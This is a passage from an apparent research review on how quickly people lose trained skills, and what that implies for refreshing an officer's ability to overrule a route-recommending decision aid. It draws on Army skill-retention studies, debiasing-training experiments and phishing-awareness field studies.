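Several of the ten questions fit the officer's task badly. Those about steps, order and built-in checks suit a task whose parts an observer can see. Rose and colleagues count identifying a tank as one step, however many details the soldier weighs, because nobody can watch the soldier weigh them. By that reasoning the officer's decision is also one step, though the total stays the same because a single step earns 25 points and the five-step version earns 14 + 0 + 11. A soldier who assembles a machine gun wrongly may find that a part does not fit, but an officer who approves a bad route usually gets no such sign of the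 mistake.

The questions about thinking and facts fit better, and such questions did most to explain which tasks soldiers forgot. But none of the ten questions is about the aid, so the officer's total would be the same whether the aid erred once in 200 recommendations or once in 2,000. The total also wouldn't change if an update introduced a new kind of error.

The biggest difficulty is setting the pass mark. Sayala and colleagues note that the method assumes everyone is fully proficient at the start. Trainers can ensure this for a fixed drill by repeating it until each soldier gets it right. There is no natural equivalent for overruling an aid, because a test needs one standard for when the aid's recommendation is wrong and another for when it is right.

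Suppose a test contains 20 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones, and an officer passes by overruling at least 16 of the wrong ones and no more than 2 of the right ones. A freshly trained officer who overrules 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones would pass only about 43% of the time. Once those rates have dropped to 50% and 5%, the chance of passing is below 1%. The skill then seems to have vanished, although the officer has lost half of the training gain in sensitivity (d′), as in the earlier example. An officer whose sensitivity was intact but whose threshold for overruling had risen by the same amount would pass only about 5% of the time, so a trainer could not tell from the test results which officer needs which refresher.

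The artillery results are distorted in a similar way. Four months after training, only 9% of soldiers passed the test of choosing ammunition, although the soldiers tested got 69% of its steps right on average.

### The tasks soldiers lost first

The year before the artillery tests, the same project had trained 165 infantry soldiers on 18 tasks, until each soldier had done every task once without error. Two months later the researchers tested a third of the soldiers. Rose and colleagues report that none could name the vehicles they had learned to recognise, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. They still did well on some physical tasks. Over the next two months, performance declined further on most of the mental tasks but stayed about the same on most of the physical ones.

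Of the tasks in the project, telling friendly vehicles from enemy ones is the closest to override discrimination. Both are two-way decisions that depend on small cues, and a mistake in either may not be immediately apparent. Soldiers passed only if they made no errors, so they may have remembered more than the result suggests. The finding still counts against using the half-loss time of six and a half months, which comes from motor skills, as a safe estimate for the skill of judging an aid's advice.

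The artillery soldiers' mistakes suggest that steps are easier to forget when they seem arbitrary. When aligning the telescope, for example, soldiers consistently forgot to subtract 2.3 units from the elevation to allow for an off-centre hole in the barrel, or got the subtraction wrong. To choose ammunition, they had to match each spoken command to a fuze that gave no clue to its use. In the test of the aiming instrument, many remembered that they had to set two scales to zero and one but mixed up the combination. Rose and colleagues suspected that these soldiers had memorised the procedure without understanding what it checked.

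An instruction to reject any route that relies on a bridge report more than three days old could seem just as arbitrary to an officer. It makes more sense to an officer who knows that the aid treats old reports as new, and that officer could also work out what to do with an old flood warning. The Army project did not compare teaching with and without reasons, so teaching the reasons is a plausible but untested remedy.

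### Job aids and extra practice

The best evidence for job aids in this research comes from the project's first year, when mechanics repaired tracked vehicles with technical manuals open beside them. After two months without practice, they averaged less than one error per task but took considerably longer than at the end of training. Rose and colleagues concluded that a mechanic who could follow the manual had little to remember, and that the mechanics had taken their time to get things right because the work had no time limit.

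The study had no group working without manuals, so it cannot show how much the manuals helped. But the pattern fits the trade-off between speed and accuracy seen in other retention studies. A checklist could therefore stop helping on a shift that leaves the officer no time to consult it.

A job aid helps only if people use it. One artillery test required soldiers to open the manual at the right section before they took apart the gun's breech. On the first attempt, only 21% did. The researchers noticed that it was nearly impossible to prop the manual open where a soldier could read it while using both hands on the heavy parts. After training, 72% to 88% opened it at the later tests. An officer who accepts four in ten recommendations without reading them is also unlikely to consult a card. Prompts that appear next to the recommendation, or that require the officer to enter the date of the bridge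 report, would be harder to ignore, though officers could learn to click through them without reading them.

Another way to protect a skill is overlearning, which means continuing to practise after the first correct performance. Rose and colleagues cite earlier Army studies in which overlearning improved retention. In their own experiments, every soldier practised each task until he did it once without error, then kept practising half of the tasks until he had done each one correctly twice more.

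Two months later, the extra practice had clearly helped with some artillery tasks. Among soldiers who had received it, 96% could reassemble a machine gun, against 74% of the others, and 80% could record the required information at a gun position, against 31%. On most tasks the difference was small or inconsistent. At four months, soldiers with extra practice did worse at reassembling the breech (61% against 80%), and the overall advantage had disappeared. The mechanics, who had manuals, showed no consistent benefit from extra practice.

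Two more correct performances add little practice, and the soldiers' own training between tests may have evened out the groups. Repeating the same case would probably help an officer even less, because the officer could memorise the answer. Extra practice in override discrimination would need different errors that share the same cause.

### Command-system software

More recent Army studies tested people on computer systems used in vehicles and command posts, and are the closest military evidence on staff software. They measured whether people could still operate the system, for example by drawing a route or sending a report. None tested whether people could judge if the system's advice was wrong. The studies are most relevant to whether the officer can still find and open the information needed for a check.

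Officers have long thought that digital skills fade quickly, and Goodwin, who reviewed research on digital-skill training for the Army in 2006, agreed. Early measurements were inconsistent. *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course (ICCC)* (Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with an older vehicle system in which the number of soldiers proficient at drawing map overlays fell by 52% within 30 days, and the number proficient at sending reports fell by 23%. In a study of intelligence staff, by contrast, 21 people tested two months after training showed 90% proficiency, and two people tested after a year scored 78%.

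Goodwin and colleagues' own study concerned FBCB2, a system that shows the positions of friendly and enemy units on a digital map and carries messages between them. They tested 54 infantry captains at the end of a two-day course and again eight weeks later, with no practice on the system in between. The captains completed 72% of 13 practical tasks correctly at first and 62% at the retest. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant loss:

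- placing and centring their own icon on the map, from 87% of captains to 63%
- creating an address group, from 74% to 55%
- drawing a route, from 46% to 26%.

The captains' overall loss was mild compared with what the 1985 formula predicts for the officer's task. Their average score at eight weeks was 86% of its starting level, whereas the formula predicts that only 60% of officers could still do the task, even with a checklist. The gap could be due to the different tasks or to the captains' background, since 72% of them had used FBCB2 in combat and many were refreshing an old skill.

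Their scores on a written test barely changed, from 40% to 38%, but results on individual questions shifted widely in both directions. The share who knew the maximum size of a certain kind of message dropped from 69% to 24%, about what guessing would produce on a four-choice question. The share who knew what a tool for checking lines of sight could show them rose from 48% to 67%. The researchers describe the question about the tool as fairly intuitive for someone with a military background. The message limit was a bare number, and as with the artillery drills, people seem to have forgotten what they could not work out.

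Bink, Wampler and Cage (2011), in *The Retention of Digital Skills*, studied Command Post of the Future, a system closer to the officer's work that lets staff build maps, schedules and briefings in a shared workspace. Users choose their own way through a task, and the screen gives few cues about what to do next or whether they have finished. Thirty soldiers took a practical test after a 24-hour course and a similar test about five weeks later. The proportion of skills performed correctly fell from 94% to 83%. The largest drop was in importing and displaying a product that someone else had shared, from 94% to 74%.

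Bink and colleagues classify 9 of the 18 skills as "not retained", meaning only that the drop was statistically significant. These include creating a unit on the map, which fell from 99% to 95%, but not setting access privileges, which fell from 85% to 73%. A trainer who refreshed only the "not retained" skills would spend time on one that nearly everyone still had and skip one that people got wrong in more than a quarter of attempts. The researchers advise against general claims about how quickly digital skills fade, because the results differ so much between systems and between skills on the same system.

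Better retention on Command Post of the Future correlated with experience on ordinary computers (correlation 0.42) but not with military experience. General computer experience was also the best single predictor of the captains' practical scores on FBCB2. Both systems share conventions with office software, so people who use computers a lot may have been practising parts of the skill without touching the military system. Similarly, the officer's daily work would maintain the ability to open reports, but it would do little to maintain knowledge of where the aid makes mistakes.

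Eight of the thirty soldiers had used Command Post of the Future between the two tests, seven of them only once. These eight retained no more than the others. A comparison this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, but these soldiers practiced about as rarely as the officer, who has one override opportunity about every five weeks. Their results provide no evidence that practice at that rate is enough to maintain a skill.

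## Delayed tests of training against biased judgment

Courses that teach people to avoid cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment, resemble reliance training more closely than weapons drills do, because they teach people to distrust an answer that looks right and involve no motor skill. Tatel and Ackerman's half-loss time of 6.5 months comes only from motor skills, so delayed tests of these courses add evidence on how fast a non-motor skill fades. The main difference from reliance training is that the tempting answer comes from a person's own intuition, not from a machine.

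Researchers have seldom tested such courses after a delay. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for studies that retested people at least two weeks after training, or that checked whether the training changed real behaviour in a different setting. Only 12 of 52 articles qualified, and they reported 17 experiments in total. The longest follow-up was 12 weeks, and only one study hid its test inside a realistic decision. Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, and many of the same biases recurred across studies, so the 17 experiments cover a fairly narrow range of training methods and biases.

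### One session, retested after two or three months

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments for a US intelligence research agency, each on three biases that affect intelligence analysts. People took a test, then either played a computer game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video, and immediately took a second test. They took a third test online, after 8 weeks in one experiment (196 people) and after 12 weeks in the other (192 people). The video explained the biases and showed acted-out examples. In the game, players investigated a case and made decisions likely to bring out their biases. After each level, they got feedback on their own answers, advice on doing better and practice problems.

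The table shows how far bias scores fell below their level before training.

| Training | Fall straight after training | Fall at the delayed test | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 75% |
| Video, 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | All |
| Game, 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 74% |
| Video, 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 75% |

About a fifth of the participants did not take the delayed test, so the shares in the last column are approximate. Practice with feedback gave people a larger initial improvement, but they did not keep a larger share of it. The game's advantage over the video was still clear at 8 weeks but fell just short of statistical significance at 12 weeks.

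Some biases returned faster than others. Over eight weeks, the game's effect on confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes, shrank from 1.09 to 0.58 SD. Its effect on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people, fell only from 0.98 to 0.89 SD. These figures seem to be scaled by how much individual changes varied, so they are not comparable with the losses in the retention meta-analyses. Confirmation bias is more worrying for the logistics officer, who may look only for reasons to accept the recommended route.

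People also lost their knowledge of the biases faster than their improvement in judgment. Morewedge and colleagues separately tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the 8-week experiment, the video group's average score on this test rose from 35 to 69 points and then dropped to 51, a loss of more than half the gain, although their improvement in judgment held. The game group lost nearly half of its gain in knowledge and a quarter of its improvement in judgment. A written quiz could therefore overstate how much an officer's judgment has faded. But an officer also needs to know where the aid errs, and that knowledge may also fade quickly.

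### Active practice and passive instruction

In *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game*, Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016) gave 301 students a 14-minute slideshow lecture, a game lasting up to an hour, or the lecture followed by the game. They retested everyone after four weeks and concluded that the benefits had lasted for students given both but faded for the rest.

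Among the individual biases, that pattern appears clearly only for stereotyping. For anchoring, which means letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, neither the lecture nor the game worked alone, even at first, but the combination worked and its effect lasted. The combined group got better at judging small samples, then slipped a little. All three groups improved about equally at taking account of how common something is. No training cured the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. The combined group trained the longest, so the extra time may explain its advantage.

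Games may work because they provide practice and feedback. Poos, van den Bosch and Janssen (2017) point out in *Battling bias* that earlier comparisons gave the game and video groups different content and examples. They gave 80 people the same detective stories, either as a game or as text, and trained half of each group in critical thinking along the way. The training helped, though not equally for every bias and test, and readers did about as well as players. An armed force could probably get much of the benefit from written cases, as long as officers decide each one and then learn whether they were right.

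The game's lead over passive instruction may also shrink with time. Korteling and colleagues describe two experiments by Rhodes and colleagues that compared several games with a video about the same biases. In one, four of the five games beat the video after eight weeks, but in the other, none of the three did after 12 weeks.

### A second session

In Clegg, Martey and colleagues (2014), *Game-based Training to Mitigate Three Forms of Cognitive Bias*, 335 students played a training game once, played it twice 7 to 10 days apart, or watched a video. The second session made no difference to scores immediately after training, but the students who had it did better eight weeks later, a benefit that testing only at the end of the course would have missed.

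Korteling and colleagues report that the delayed benefit appeared only for confirmation bias. But they describe a similar pattern in a later experiment on other biases, *Effective Mitigation of Anchoring Bias, Projection Bias, and Representativeness Bias* (Clegg, McKernan and colleagues, 2015). Its sessions were 10 to 12 days apart, and the benefit of the second session appeared only at the 12-week test.

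In two large experiments by Bessarabova and colleagues, also in the review, a second session of the training game reduced the bias blind spot further at first, but eight weeks later people who had played once did just as well as those who had played twice. Six studies in the review compared one session with two. Four favoured two sessions for at least some biases, one found only a temporary advantage, and one found no difference.

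It is also unclear why a second session sometimes helps. The students in the 2014 experiment who played twice had about 34 minutes more practice, and no group did both sessions on one day, so the effect of the extra practice cannot be separated from that of the gap between sessions. The gap may well have contributed, since spreading practice out helps people remember many other kinds of material. Only 59% of the students took the delayed test, and they may have been the more diligent ones. A second session within two weeks is closer to a longer course than to a refresher, and none of these experiments tested a second session after several months.

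### A hidden test in a business course

People filling in a questionnaire about judgment know that their judgment is being tested, while an officer on an ordinary shift gets no such reminder. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, hid their test in a course for graduate business students in Paris. The students signed up for sessions with the detective game from the 8-week experiment. The test was a decision each student made in a class with a different teacher, about whether a racing team should compete or withdraw.

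The researchers chose a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The story and the prize money favoured racing, but anyone who carefully compared two graphs would see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Some students happened to play the game before they were given the case, and those who had not yet played it served as the untrained group.

Among the 182 trained students, 58.8% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained students, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to race. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives this 19% figure, but the abstract in one printing of the article gives 29%, which does not fit the reported results. Korteling and colleagues state the result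 correctly at one point but later describe it as transfer in about 19% of the students. Based on the percentages above, training changed the decision of about 13 students in every 100.

There is little evidence that this effect lasted. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had trained up to 11 days before the case and those who had trained 43 to 52 days before it. The group that trained up to 11 days before can be split using the paper's results for students who trained close to the date of the case.

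| When the student trained | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Not before the case | 108 | 72% |
| Up to 3 days before | 50 | 48% |
| 4 to 11 days before | 75 | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63% |

If this pattern is real, much of the benefit disappeared within days and the rest lasted for more than a month. The fitted lines for motor skills also drop quickly at first. But the groups are small, and the difference between the 3-day group and the 4-to-11-day group could be due to chance.

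The skill may have faded between the two delays, even though the difference between them was not significant. By a standard calculation, the true change could be anything from a further improvement of 9 points to a loss of 22 points, and a loss of 15 points would cancel the whole benefit. The 57 students with the longest delay, taken alone, did not differ significantly from the untrained students. Students chose their own sessions, so the groups may have differed to begin with, although the overall effect of training remained after adjustment for grades and test scores.

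### Whether trainees learn a skill or a trick

Korteling and colleagues suspect that trainees often learn a "trick", a rule for one kind of problem, without changing their underlying way of thinking. The game in the Paris study, for example, presents confirmation bias as a problem of hypothesis testing. Students could learn to look for evidence against a hypothesis when a problem is clearly about one, and still favour evidence that suits their views everywhere else. Korteling and colleagues also argue that many biases come from the basic workings of the brain, which a short course is unlikely to change.

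Several results suggest that people learned more than a very narrow trick. Morewedge and colleagues tested six types of question on confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. People also improved on the other three, by 0.79 SD straight after training and 0.65 SD eight weeks later. In both experiments by Clegg and colleagues, an outside group confirmed the main finding with its own questions, which the game's designers had never seen. The racing case also looked nothing like the problems in the game.

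Oddly, people seem to have kept more of their improvement on the untaught questions than on the taught ones, where the effect dropped from 0.78 SD to 0.24 SD. (Once the researchers adjusted for scores before training, the two sets of questions ended up about level.) Some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests three times, but the experiment had no untrained group to check this. Rhodes and colleagues did include people who watched an unrelated video, and these people were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it. They improved less than people who played the games, so practice at the test explains only some of the gain.

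Studies that compare trained and untrained people tend to find modest effects. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials among students. The pooled average benefit across 41 of them was 0.26 SD, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. The abstract reports no separate estimate for delayed tests, so the pooled average does not measure how long the benefit lasts.

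Teaching people to recognise the same error in different situations might give them a skill they can apply more widely. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) tested this for ten biases with 154 people, comparing it with training that explained the biases and how to counter them. According to Korteling and colleagues, the only benefit that lasted four weeks was an improvement in the combined score for four statistical errors, and no single bias improved significantly. Of those who had practised with analogies for these statistical errors, 58% said the training had changed at least one of their decisions, against 32% of the comparison group, but people's memories of their own decisions are weak evidence.

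A narrow rule is less of a problem in reliance training, which usually concerns one aid. "Check the date of the bridge report" may be the right rule for the officer to learn, although it won't help with other kinds of error.

A more serious worry for the officer is that people may do well on these tests by rejecting whatever looks tempting, which the tests often cannot detect. In Lee and colleagues' anchoring test, students saw a number and then estimated, for example, how much money was in a jar of pennies. They scored as less biased the further their estimate was from that number, even though the picture had no known right answer. The racing case had a right answer, but there was no matching case in which racing was the better choice. Such tests resemble a reliance test with only wrong recommendations, so a better score could mean that people got better at telling when the tempting answer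 is wrong, or just that they became more willing to reject it.

The reasons the Paris students wrote down fit a lower threshold at least as well. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, versus 2.07) but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive clue. Sellier and colleagues considered whether training had merely made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect on racing remained after the researchers controlled for confidence. This is some evidence against mere caution, but only a second case in which racing was the right decision could settle the question.

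### What 12 weeks leaves open about a year

Recent work still lacks long follow-ups. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 56 professionals who help a European government assess dangers such as floods and terrorism, along with 116 master's students. After a lecture and group exercise totaling about 40 minutes, confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that experienced staff can benefit as much as the students in most earlier studies. But everyone took the second test right after the exercise, so the study did not measure whether the improvement lasted. It also found almost no correlation between people's estimates of their own bias and their measured bias, which is a reason not to let officers decide for themselves when they need a refresher.

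Korteling and colleagues call for follow-ups of at least a year. Studies of training to spot phishing emails have come closer to that than studies of training against biased judgment, whose results are consistent with very different outcomes after a year. In the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues, about three-quarters of the game's effect remained at the delayed test. The table shows how much would remain after 52 weeks under three assumptions that fit those results equally well.

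| How the loss continues | Left after a year, from the 8-week result | Left after a year, from the 12-week result |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount lost each week | None (gone by week 33) | None (gone by week 46) |
| Same proportion lost each week | 16% | 27% |
| No further loss after the delayed test | 75% | 74% |

If the loss continues in either of the first two ways, half of the gain disappears after roughly four to six months. That is a little sooner than the 6.5 months for accuracy in motor skills, which fits the suspicion that mental skills fade somewhat faster. If the loss stops, people keep more than half of the gain. Combining the 8-week and 12-week results into one curve would not help, because they involve different games and biases. Researchers would have to retest people at several points after the same kind of training, including some well beyond 12 weeks.

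The officer also spends the year between tests working every day with an aid that is nearly always right, whereas the participants spent their 12 weeks in ordinary life, where nothing in particular taught them to trust tempting answers again. That daily experience could raise the officer's threshold for overruling the aid faster than these experiments suggest, even if the officer remembers the training as well as the participants did.

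## Follow-up studies of training to spot phishing and AI-generated faces

A phishing email poses as a message from a trusted sender to make the reader open a dangerous link or file, or give away a password. Spotting one is much like the logistics officer's job, because most emails are genuine, just as most recommended routes are sound, and the reader has to pick out the few bad ones. A miss can let an attacker into the network, while a false alarm leaves a genuine request unanswered. Researchers can therefore score both tasks with sensitivity (d′, how well a person separates bad items from good ones) and criterion (how readily a person judges an item to be bad). Unlike an aid's accidental errors, phishing emails are meant to deceive.

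### A German public office over a year

The study that comes closest to providing a one-year retention curve for this kind of judgment is *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020). It followed staff at a German state surveying office after a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours on general security, phishing and passwords. Instructors showed example emails, asked the audience whether each was phishing, and explained the answer.

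The researchers then invited different groups of employees to take an online test at different delays, so practice at the test could not inflate the later scores. Each person judged screenshots of ten phishing and ten genuine emails. Eight of the phishing emails had plausible content and a dangerous link, and the screenshots already showed the address behind the link. The analysis covers 409 employees, after excluding 26 who admitted looking things up and four who called every email phishing.

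The error rates in the table come from *When Awareness Fades and There Is No Support* (Berens, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the same first author under a new surname. The d′ values are averages of each person's d′, so they are higher than a d′ calculated from the average error rates.

| When tested | People | Phishing caught | Genuine emails called phishing | d′ | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
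| Before the tutorial | 72 | 62% | 31% | 1.11 | – |
| Just after | 35 | 80% | 21% | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 71% | 25% | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months | 37 | 73% | 30% | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months | 54 | 66% | 27% | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months | 36 | 70% | 26% | 1.55 | 43% |

Half of the gain was gone after about four months, sooner than the 6.5 months for accuracy in motor skills. The four-month figure is for d′ itself, so it needs no conversion. The scores before and just after training happen to be close to the officer's 1.16 and 2.12.

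People's tendency to label emails as phishing did not change significantly, so most of the loss was in their ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails. Between four and six months, the share of phishing caught did not fall, but false alarms rose from 25% to 30%. A security manager who counted only caught phishing emails would have seen no decline.

### What "no longer significant" means

Employees tested at four months did significantly better than those tested before the tutorial (p = 0.034), but those tested at six months did not (p = 0.123). Reinheimer and colleagues concluded that the effect had worn off by six months. Berens makes the stronger claim that awareness dropped back to its starting level between the fourth and sixth months, which the data do not show.

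At six months, d′ was still 0.34 higher than before the tutorial (p = 0.123). If the tutorial had no lasting effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. That doesn't rule out a lasting benefit. Given the size and spread of the two groups, the true advantage could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.76, which is three-quarters of the original gain.

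There is also no evidence of a sudden drop between the fourth and sixth months. The groups tested at those times differ by 0.15, less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.24). The 127 people tested at 6, 8 or 12 months have an average d′ of 1.45. Their advantage over the untrained group is about twice its standard error, so some of the gain, roughly a third, probably survived. The pattern looks more like a quick early loss followed by a plateau than a steady decline to zero.

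The groups were not perfectly matched. People in the "before" and "just after" groups had missed the main October sessions and attended later ones, and the test was voluntary. Some of the variation in the table may reflect who chose to take the test.

### Reminders after six months

At six months, Reinheimer and colleagues gave four other groups a reminder and tested them straight away. One group read a text with the tutorial's phishing content, one watched a video that presented the same content as a story, and one explored two interactive phishing emails with explanations at marked points. These three reminders took most people between seven and ten minutes. The fourth group got a three-minute text with only the advice on detection.

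The researchers retested the first three groups six months later, but could link only some of the new answers to people's earlier ones. The last column shows d′ at six months, with the number of people in brackets.

| Reminder at 6 months | Phishing caught | Genuine emails called phishing | d′ straight after | d′ at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 30% | 1.45 | 1.55 (36) |
| Text | 75% | 32% | 1.61 | 1.93 (17) |
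| Video | 76% | 30% | 1.80 | 1.77 (17) |
| Interactive emails | 82% | 36% | 1.73 | 1.96 (12) |
| Short text | 72% | 29% | 1.56 | Not retested |

People given any of the three longer reminders did significantly better than the untrained group, both immediately and six months later. The paper's conclusion lists only the video and the interactive emails as having lasting effects, but its figures show that the text's effect lasted too. The office decided to send the video and the interactive emails every six months.

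These results are weaker evidence for reminders than they seem, because the reported tests compare each group with employees who had not yet had the tutorial, rather than with trained employees who got no reminder. At 12 months, people in the three reminder groups together averaged about 0.37 higher than people who got no reminder. That is encouraging, but the difference is only about 1.6 times the standard error, so chance could explain it. The text group's apparent rise from 1.61 to 1.93 without further training also suggests that the people who came back were better than average.

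The interactive emails changed both how well people could tell phishing from genuine emails (d′) and how readily they called an email phishing (the criterion). People who used them caught the most phishing, but they also called 36% of genuine emails phishing, more than before any training. The video improved d′ without significantly shifting the criterion. The interactive emails showed people only phishing, and a reminder built only from the aid's mistakes could similarly lead the officer to mistake more of the aid's sound recommendations for errors. Including some sound recommendations in the reminder would be a sensible precaution.

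### An online course and the tricks people forget

Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, tested people five months after training to narrow down when to send a reminder. They turned the tutorial into an online course of 12 chapters, which took just under two hours on average and had exercises that students had to pass before moving on. The students' d′ rose from 1.28 to 2.66 and was still 2.47 at five months, so they had kept 86% of the gain. Berens and colleagues recommend a reminder after about six months, although a loss this small gives no particular reason to choose six months over a longer interval.

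However, the analysis includes only 16 of the 46 students who started, and they judged the same screenshots all three times. They were also young and used to online courses, whereas 60% of the surveying office's staff were over 50. The compulsory exercises may have helped, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from these differences.

The students' threshold seems to have drifted back even though their discrimination held up. The threshold, measured as the criterion, rose from 0.02 just after the course to 0.25 at five months, a change just short of significance. Berens and colleagues describe this as a return towards overcaution. By the standard formula, though, a higher criterion means less caution, which is consistent with the error rates. Students missed more phishing (15%, up from 10%) and raised fewer false alarms (6%, down from 9%). Months of mostly genuine email could have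 this effect, just as months of mostly good routes could make the officer less cautious.

Both studies recorded which tricks people caught, and the same trick caused trouble in each.

| Trick | Office: before, just after, 4 months, 12 months | Students: before, just after, 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Web address unrelated to the supposed sender | 78%, 91%, 89%, 84% | 66%, 100%, 100% |
| Dangerous attachment | 35%, 54%, 62%, 61% | 47%, 94%, 84% |
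| Small change to a familiar address | 47%, 67%, 47%, 44% | 46%, 71%, 42% |

People soon lost all their improvement at spotting small changes in addresses, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", but kept most or all of their improvement at spotting dangerous attachments. Each trick was tested with only one to three screenshots, but the pattern is more believable because the studies agree. A rule about file types is easy to apply once a person remembers it, whereas reading an address letter by letter takes effort every time. "Check the date of the bridge report" resembles the attachment rule, so the officer might retain it longer than the ability to notice that a route is subtly wrong.

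Berens also compares these two formats with a third, a five-minute video whose benefit was still significant after eight weeks among 22 people. The formats can't be ranked from this comparison, because each study used different people and delays. In a separate experiment, an on-screen warning that drew attention to the link's address worked better than the video. Only the video and warning together brought detection of small address changes close to the maximum. Similarly, a prompt beside the recommendation might help the officer most with the errors that are hardest to correct through training.

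### Simulated attacks in working inboxes

Many employers send staff imitation phishing emails and count how many people click. Anyone who clicks is usually shown a page of advice, a method called embedded training. These exercises test people while they are busy with something else, as the officer will be.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results of the long studies. Over 12 months, the researchers sent more than 13,000 simulated attacks to over 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European holding company. Employees who fell for one had to complete a short course before resuming work. The share of attacks that succeeded dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

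There was no untrained group, so other causes could explain much of that drop. Some emails fooled nobody and one fooled 36% of its recipients, so each month's rate depends heavily on which email was sent. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many staff were on holiday. Tóth and colleagues also credit the training with the fact that about 70% of people who fell for one attack never fell for another. But if everyone received ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of falling for each (the overall rate), and learned nothing, about 78% of those who fell once would not fall again. Training continued all year, so at best the study shows that repeated training can maintain a skill, and it does not estimate how fast the skill fades.

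Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of a health system in San Diego. Employees in the untrained control group who clicked saw only an error page, while the other four groups got different kinds of training page. Trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Failure rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a fake password notice to 30.8% for a fake change in vacation policy.

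Most people received little training. In a typical round, about 10% of employees clicked, so the rest saw no advice. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later attack, but people who finish such exercises may already be more careful.

The same employees also took a compulsory online security course every year, at different times, so Ho and colleagues could check whether people clicked more often as time passed since the course. They found no relationship over a year or more. This could mean that the course's effect never fades or that the course had no effect. Since the analysis had no group that had never taken the course, it cannot rule out the first explanation, but the second seems much more likely given how little other training achieved with the same employees.

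A study at a second employer had a similar result. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm to a lecture, a lecture with interactive exercises, or no training. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Neither kind of training significantly changed how often people clicked or reported the email. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

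### Why sorting tests and click rates disagree

Training seems to work when people sort screenshots and to do almost nothing when they read their own email. This is partly because the training differed. The German employees sat through a tutorial lasting hours, while many people in San Diego closed the training web page within seconds. But the results could differ even after identical training, because people taking a sorting test are told to look for phishing and have to judge every item, while people reading their ordinary email first have to think of checking.

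A simple model shows how much this matters:

click rate = share tempted × (1 − share who check × share of phishing that checkers catch)

Suppose an email tempts 15% of employees, half of those stop to check it, and checkers catch phishing as often as the German employees did in the sorting test, 62% of the time before training and 80% after. The click rate would fall from 15% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.62), or 10.4%, to 15% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.80), or 9.0%. An 18-point improvement in the sorting test would therefore reduce clicks by only 1.4 points, or by 0.3 points if one in ten tempted employees checked. Training that got more of them to check would reduce clicks far more, but a sorting test would not detect that change.

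Click rates don't account for false alarms. Someone who deletes every unexpected email scores perfectly, as does someone who never opens the message. Scaring people could therefore lower click rates without teaching them to recognize phishing. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a field study of embedded training, found that trained employees did no better than employees who got only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the reminder to be careful rather than the lessons about phishing.

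A sorting test taken without distractions would show whether the officer can still recognise bad routes, and so whether the skill has decayed. But it would overstate how many the officer stops on an ordinary shift. Seeding errors into live work gives a closer estimate of that number, provided that the trainers also count needless overrides.

### Schedules and feedback for everyone

In *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*, Luo describes an eight-month field experiment with more than 8,000 employees that compared three schedules of embedded phishing training. Luo reports in the abstract that the expanding schedule worked best, but also lists it among the schedules that did worse. Luo presumably meant to compare gaps between sessions that grow, stay equal or shrink. Growing gaps may well have worked best, but the abstract is too contradictory to base a training schedule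 on.

Earlier evidence on repetition is more modest. *School of Phish*, a field study of 515 people, found that participants still benefited from embedded training 28 days later and that a second training message helped.

Who gets feedback may matter as much as when they get it. University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) describes three experiments in which thousands of students received simulated attacks. Some got advice immediately if they clicked, while in other groups everyone got an explanation days later. Giving everyone feedback helped people recognise attacks for months. The researchers suggest that advice given right after a click can make people defensive, and that it leaves out everyone who happened not to click. A company that sells phishing simulations supplied software and funding for the project.

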